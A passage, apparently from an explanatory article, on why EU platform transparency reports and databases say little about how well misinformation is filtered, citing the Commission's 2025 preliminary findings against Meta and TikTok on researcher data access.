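None of these figures is specific to misinformation. A platform could recognise nudity very well and false claims very badly, and still have respectable overall recall. The reports count users' notices and the platform's responses, but the act only requires platforms to accept notices about illegal content, and most misinformation is legal. The database doesn't cover posts like those in Ireland, because it records restrictions, and a platform doesn't have to file anything when it decides to leave a false post up.

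Outside researchers could fill some of these gaps if they had better data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It also found that Meta had made it too hard for users to report illegal content and challenge decisions. Meta denied breaking the law and said it had already changed its reporting, appeals and data tools (The Irish Times, *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online*, 2025). TikTok said it was committed to transparency. But even full access to public posts wouldn't let researchers calculate a filter's recall, because the posts it has removed are no longer public.
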